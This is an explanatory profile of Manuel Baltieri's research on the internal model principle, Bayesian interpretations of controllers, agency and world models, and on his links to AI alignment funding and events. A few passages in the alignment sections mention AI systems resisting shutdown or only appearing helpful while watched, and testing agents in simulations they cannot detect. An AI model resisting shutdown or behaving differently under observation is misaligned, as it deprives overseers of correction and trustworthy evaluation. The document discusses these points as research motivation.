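Suppose the sea in a harbour goes through four stages each day: first high tide (0), first low tide (1), second high tide (2) and second low tide (3), then back to 0. A gate alternates between closed and open. Stages 0 and 2 map to closed, and stages 1 and 3 map to open. From stage 2, the sea moves to stage 3, which maps to open, and the closed gate also moves to open. The same check works for the other stages, so the gate models the sea.

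Not every grouping passes. If stages 0 and 1 both mapped to "closed", the gate would have to stay closed after stage 0 but open after stage 1, and no rule based only on the gate's own state could produce both results.

### The assumptions behind the principle

The principle concerns an environment, a plant and a controller, connected like the weather, a room and its thermostat. The controller must also succeed, meaning that the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.

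A further assumption is that, once the system has settled, the plant no longer affects how the controller's state changes. The reasoning is that a controller responds to errors, and none are left. Baltieri and colleagues call this a strong assumption and give a common case that violates it. A controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of its target must continue reacting to the noise.

With these assumptions, they prove that the settled controller models the whole settled system, which consists of the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The map just takes the overall state and returns the controller's part of it.

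The control theorists Hepburn and Wonham reached a more familiar conclusion, that the controller models the environment. This conclusion also requires assuming that each state of the settled environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. In the harbour, the gate would always have to be in the same position at the first high tide, with the water behind it at the same level. If that level varied from day to day, the assumption would fail, even if every level was acceptable. Baltieri and colleagues consider this assumption strong too, and hard to motivate in practice. They regard the theorem about the whole system as the stronger result because it doesn't need this assumption.

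Their account also changes the sense in which an internal model is "internal". The model is a map between two systems, so it exists in a designer's or theorist's description of them, not as a component of the controller. The gate's machinery need not contain a tide table. The map shows that the controller's workings reflect those of the larger system, which is a fact about both systems.

### Reading a model as a belief

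To connect this with Bayesian inference, Baltieri and colleagues reverse the map, so that each state of the model stands for the set of original states that map to it. The closed gate, state 0, stands for the belief {0, 2}, meaning that the tide is high but could be either of the two high tides. When the gate opens, its new state stands for {1, 3}. The sea has meanwhile moved from 0 or 2 to 1 or 3, so the new belief is correct.

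This is a simple form of Bayesian filtering, the repeated updating of beliefs about a hidden state that itself changes. The beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. To count as filtering, they must change as Bayes' rule requires, given some account of how the hidden state changes and produces observations. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had proposed this kind of consistency as the test for interpreting a physical system as a Bayesian reasoner. The 2025 paper proves that every model of the control-theory kind passes this test when the systems involved have no inputs.

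It passes trivially, because observations make no difference. Suppose the gate received a report that the sea was at stage 0. In the true cycle the next stage is 1, so a competent reasoner would rule out 3. The interpretation, however, attributes to the gate a blurred version of the cycle, in which 0 and 2 can each lead to either 1 or 3. Under that version the report gives no information about the next stage, so ignoring it is consistent with Bayes' rule.

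The beliefs also never overlap, because each stage of the sea maps to a single state of the gate, so {0, 2} and {1, 3} share no members. Ordinary beliefs can overlap. For example, a person who thinks a room is at about 17 degrees and one who thinks it is at about 18 both allow for 17.5. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian interpretation is the more general notion and that the control-theory definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. They add that a single system can have many Bayesian interpretations, which again leaves the observer a choice.

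More basically, the philosopher Imran Thobani argues that the internal model principle is trivial. He says its definition of a model is so loose that it covers systems that use no model at all, so the principle cannot prove that successful agents need one. The definition in the 2025 paper is open to the same objection. Once a controller settles into one unchanging state, it counts as a model of whatever system it controls, because every state of that system maps to the controller's single state, which corresponds to the belief that anything is possible.

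Thobani's worry is therefore a strong objection to citing the principle as proof that agents need world models. It is a weaker objection to the definition, which at least makes it possible to ask how much a given model distinguishes. For example, the two-state gate distinguishes high tide from low, while a controller at rest makes no distinctions.

### Agency and the observer

Baltieri has stated his view of agency in two places, and the statements seem at first to conflict. In *Vision* he offers the "unpopular opinion" that agency is "mostly" a matter of the choices an observer makes. He compares this to the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. He adds a "less unpopular" opinion that an interesting definition of agency could come from the word "mostly". His working hypothesis, however, is that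 only a system that models relevant parts of its environment is an agent.

If agency were entirely up to the observer, no such condition on the system could hold. But the two statements are consistent if "models" means what it does in the 2025 paper. An observer decides what counts as the controller, which states are targets and which states to group together. Whether the grouping respects the dynamics is then a matter of fact. For the gate, grouping the tides into high and low respects the dynamics, but grouping them into first and second does not. The word "mostly" could allow for facts of this kind.

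The hypothesis makes modelling necessary for agency but not sufficient, so it does not imply that governors and tide gates are agents. Even a motionless controller can meet the requirement, though, so it excludes very little. What it does exclude depends mostly on the meaning of "relevant", which the 2025 paper does not define and which an observer might also have to decide.

The hypothesis also needs a meaningful way to separate an agent from its environment, which Baltieri describes as of "paramount importance". The 2025 paper takes the division into environment, plant and controller as given. Markov blankets were the best-known proposal for deriving such a division, but he had helped to show that they do not provide it. According to his *List of presentations*, he was still lecturing on Markov blankets in October 2023, at Sussex, and that month in Oxford he asked whether the free energy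 and internal model principles could together guide the study of agents.

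## Agency research at Araya and the turn to AI alignment

Baltieri gave that Oxford talk at an event called "Active Inference meets AI Alignment". AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He had first spoken to people in this field seven months earlier, at a Tokyo meeting that his employer helped to organise.

### Three talks in 2023

Araya and Conjecture, an AI safety company, held the Japan AI Alignment Conference on 11 and 12 March 2023. Their *Event details* puts attendance at 30 to 40 people, from organisations including RIKEN, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that pioneered mathematical work on alignment. In their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the hosts wrote that they wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and expose Western researchers to different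 ideas about safety from Japan.

Baltieri's talk was titled "A relational theory of agency (and goals?)". He had begun working full time on theories of agents and environments at Araya only five months earlier. After the meeting, Araya, where Baltieri was already on staff, hired at least one researcher to keep working on alignment full time, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*.

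His former supervisors were also turning to AI safety. At the 2023 ALIFE conference in Sapporo, which Baltieri helped to run, McGregor and Buckley organised a special session with Rory Greig on questions that AI safety shares with artificial life. The session was titled "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency", according to AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023*.

In October 2023 Baltieri spoke at two alignment events in Oxford. His *List of presentations* includes the talk on the free energy and internal model principles and "Minimal agency", which he gave at "Agent Foundations for Alignment: Clear Thinking for Messy Minds". Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and beliefs.

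### Why alignment researchers want a definition of agency

Many worries about advanced AI concern its goals. A system might pursue an aim its makers did not intend, or resist being switched off because that would interfere with its aim. Checking for this requires knowing what it takes for a system to have an aim. A definition loose enough to include the Watt governor would be little help in judging whether an AI system is dangerous. A very strict definition could miss a system that pursues a goal without storing it anywhere in readable form.

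Boundaries also matter to AI alignment, because a rule that an AI system must not interfere with a person or company needs some account of where that person or company begins and ends. In *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited mathematical work on the "boundaries" of systems that people want to protect from harm. How to define these boundaries is close to the question that Markov blankets had failed to settle.

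Not everyone in the field is sure that the lack of a definition is so serious. In *We are confused about agency*, a researcher deeply involved in agent foundations says people there often repeat the title phrase, usually to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is finished. The researcher calls the phrase a "membership signal" and is unsure whether it is true. Companies have built very capable AI without a definition of agency. Those who want a definition hope it will lead to guarantees, which testing alone cannot give.

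### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) tries to bring people with backgrounds like Baltieri's into AI safety. Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ started it in 2021 to draw on fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS compares AI to bridge building. Early builders worked by trial and error and many bridges fell down, but engineers can now state how likely a bridge is to fail under a given load. PIBBSS wants AI to reach that stage faster than bridge building did.

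PIBBSS runs a summer fellowship that pairs researchers, who usually have a doctorate or are close to one, with mentors who work on AI alignment. In January 2024 it added an affiliate programme for longer projects. One affiliate was Fernando Rosas, a complex systems specialist at Sussex who became one of Baltieri's main co-authors. PIBBSS also held a workshop called "Agent Foundations for AI Alignment" in October 2023, where Baltieri probably gave his talk on minimal agency.

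Rosas and another co-author, Franz Nowak, list PIBBSS as an affiliation on papers they wrote with Baltieri, who lists only Araya and Sussex. If Baltieri has had a PIBBSS affiliation of his own, its kind, dates and project are not public.

### The physical and intentional stances

Baltieri's clearest institutional tie to AI safety is a grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency. He leads "Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI" with Martin Biehl of Cross Labs and Nathaniel Virgo, now at the University of Hertfordshire. It is one of 15 funded projects listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. ARIA's call of January 2025 offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for projects of up to two years, and the agency expected most to cost less than the maximum. ARIA lists only the projects' titles and leaders, so the description that follows is inferred from the two stances and the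 leaders' other work.

Dennett distinguishes two ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can take the physical stance and work from its circuits and the laws of physics, or take the intentional stance, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move. The second method is far quicker, but it goes wrong if the computer is trying to do something else. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats attributing wants and knowledge in this way as a form of compression, which people choose because it predicts well in a particular context.

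For AI safety, each stance might make up for a weakness in the other. An assistant that aims to help and one that aims to look helpful while people are watching may behave identically in every test, so behaviour alone does not show which goal to attribute. Developers have a complete physical description of their system, but they cannot tell from its billions of numbers what it is trying to do. A theory joining the stances would state which mechanisms justify which attributions, so that engineers could check a claim about a system's goals against its workings.

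In their 2025 paper on the internal model principle, the three leaders had already worked with Capucci on interpreting physical states as beliefs. The four also wrote *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which revisits Conant and Ashby's claim.

The main obstacle, which they know well, is that a single system can have many valid interpretations. Proving that a harmless set of goals fits an AI system therefore does not rule out a harmful set that fits equally well. One would have to rule out every harmful interpretation or find a good reason to prefer one interpretation over the rest.

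### Describing a system as if it were an agent

Baltieri took a similar approach in *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, a 2025 preprint with Keisuke Suzuki. It begins with the definition of life, which biologists often base on evolution and self-maintenance. They have good mathematics for evolution but much less for self-maintenance. Baltieri and Suzuki proposed treating self-maintaining systems as a kind of agent.

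They started from an existing framework with three requirements, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar can illustrate. The bacterium is distinct from the water around it (individuality). It can do well or badly by some standard, such as finding food (normativity). And it drives its own swimming, whereas a speck of dust drifts with the current (interactional asymmetry).

The original framework treats these as facts about the agent itself. Baltieri and Suzuki asked only when one can describe a system *as if* it met them. On asymmetry, for example, they discussed how to treat an action as if someone had intervened to set it, rather than as another link in a causal chain. They put several theories into the same notation, including the free energy principle and integrated information theory (a theory of consciousness), and concluded that each has limits but that the theories could complement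 one another.

### Simulated worlds for testing AI

Another line of work, with Rosas and Alexander Boyd, began with a practical proposal to test an AI agent in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one. Accurate simulations require a lot of computation, so Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) asked in *AI in a vat* how far one can simplify them without the agent being able to notice.

Rosas and colleagues borrowed the philosophers' thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with convincing sensations. An agent interacts with its world only by acting and observing the results. If two simulations give the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. A designer can therefore choose whichever suits the purpose, but they found that no single choice is best for every purpose. One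 kind of model saves memory by using quantities that behave like probabilities but need not be true probabilities, which makes its states harder to interpret. Other models can run backwards, so investigators can trace a bad outcome to its origins.

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025), which Baltieri co-authored, shows how to split a large world model into smaller ones. Its simplest example is an agent moving on a grid, such as one of 10 by 10 squares. A single model needs 100 states for the agent's position, while two smaller models, one for the column and one for the row, need 10 each. The smaller models can run in parallel and be inspected separately.

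### Three things a world model can model

Both papers are about how to model an environment. In the August 2026 paper, Baltieri, Boyd and Rosas, joined by Filippo Torresan of Araya and Yivan Zhang of the University of Tokyo, point out that one can also model the agent, or the agent and environment together. For a driver on a road, a model of the environment predicts what the driver would see after any movement of the wheel. A model of the agent predicts what the driver would do given any view of the road. A joint model predicts how the drive goes when this driver takes this road.

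The joint model draws on embedded agency, the idea that an agent is part of the world it is trying to model. Baltieri and colleagues thank Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for work on embedded agency, for discussions and feedback. ARIA and Japan's Moonshot programme supported Baltieri's work on the paper, with ARIA's support apparently coming through the grant on the two stances.

They define the three models in the same way. A history $h$ is the record of all actions and observations so far. For the environment, two histories count as equivalent if

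$$\Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions},\, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions},\, h')$$

for every possible sequence of future actions. Each group of equivalent histories is one state of the model. Knowing the state is as useful for prediction as remembering the whole history, and no coarser grouping would predict as well. The agent model exchanges actions and observations. The joint model groups histories that give the same probabilities for everything that will actually happen, actions included.

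These groupings can be very different, even for the same agent in the same environment.

### Reset or hold

The paper's example has a hidden switch, set to 0 or 1, and two possible actions. "Reset" sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, a sensor reports the setting, but it is wrong, say, 10% of the time.

After a reset, a reading of 1 raises the probability that the switch is at 1 from one half to 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. A second reading of 1, after a hold, multiplies the odds by 9 again, because that reading is nine times as likely if the switch is at 1. The odds become 81 to 1, then 729 to 1, and the probabilities $81/82$ and $729/730$. After $n$ such readings,

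$$p_n = \frac{9^n}{9^n+1}.$$

If the next action is another hold, the chance of reading 1 is $0.1 + 0.8p_n$, which is 0.82 after one reading, about 0.890 after two and about 0.899 after three. The differences shrink but never disappear, so each belief needs its own state. Since one can always consider another hold, the environment model needs infinitely many states.

Now connect the switch to a simple controller. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds a second time before resetting again. If the reading is 0, it resets immediately. The joint model of controller and switch has only five states:

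| Controller's next action | Readings since the last reset began | Probability that the switch is at 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Irrelevant | 0.5 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, then 1 | 81/82 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three readings of 1 in a row can still happen, and they raise the probability to $729/730$. But the controller then resets, and the coin toss makes that belief useless for prediction.

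Baltieri and colleagues use this to define a restricted environment model, which has to predict observations only for actions the agent has some chance of taking at that point. Given any other action, such as a hold when the controller is certain to reset, the model returns a failure symbol and stays in a failure state from then on. In the example, this model has six states, the five in the table and the failure state.

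### The main theorem

The theorem states that if two histories share a state in the joint model, they also share one in the restricted environment model. The restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model, the extra one being the failure state. The joint model also determines all the restricted model's probabilities. If $p(a,o)$ is the probability, in some joint state, that the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the restricted model predicts

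$$\Pr(o \mid a) = \frac{p(a,o)}{\sum_{o'} p(a,o')}.$$

Suppose a less predictable agent holds half the time in one joint state, where the probability of a hold followed by a 1 is 0.41 and of a hold followed by a 0 is 0.09. The chance of reading 1 after a hold is then $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. In another joint state, the agent might hold 90% of the time but have the same 0.82 chance of reading 1 afterwards. If all other predictions about observations also agree, the restricted environment model merges the two states, because it does not need to include how often the agent chooses each action.

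The formula gives zero divided by zero for an action the agent never takes, so the theorem does not extend to the unrestricted model. In the example, the joint model puts every history that ends just before a reset into one state. The unrestricted model has to keep many of them in separate states, because it must also predict what would happen if the controller held instead.

A matching theorem holds for models of the agent, restricted to observations that the environment could produce. Here the controller needs three states, and the restriction only adds a failure state, because the unreliable sensor can produce any sequence of readings.

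### What this offers interpretability

Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have looked for signs that transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent beliefs about their environment. Baltieri and colleagues argue that before asking whether an internal state is a belief, researchers have to ask what it is a state of. A compact representation that a system learns from its own experience may describe only what happens when the system behaves as usual. The six-state model predicts perfectly while the controller keeps to its routine, but it makes no prediction about a third hold. A safety evaluator who wants to know what an AI system expects from an action it never takes would need a different model. The definitions also suggest looking for less familiar kinds of belief, such as those an AI model has about itself or about its own interaction with the world.

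The work so far is theoretical. The paper covers ideal models whose probabilities are known exactly and leaves trained AI models to future work. Applying it to them may be difficult, because the restriction excludes only actions with a probability of exactly zero. If the controller held instead of resetting even one time in a million, arbitrarily long runs of holds would become possible and the restricted model would again need infinitely many states. Language models normally give every possible next word some probability, however small, so a practical version would probably have to ignore very unlikely actions and show how much accuracy is lost as a result.

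### Public statements on AI risk

Baltieri alone has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance. The closest is the introduction to *AI in a vat*, where Rosas and colleagues wrote that increasingly advanced autonomous systems will bring "important new risks" to safety, controllability and alignment with human values. They called it imperative to develop methods that guarantee AI's safe and beneficial integration into society. They did not estimate how likely or how soon a disaster might be, or recommend any law or policy.

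On Bluesky in the first half of 2025, Baltieri mostly shared papers on mathematics, AI and cognition. He also reposted other people's comments about AI, but reposts are weak evidence of his own opinions. PIBBSS has written that it takes seriously the possibility of superintelligent AI within about 3 to 15 years. Baltieri has written papers with people affiliated with PIBBSS, but he has not said whether he agrees.
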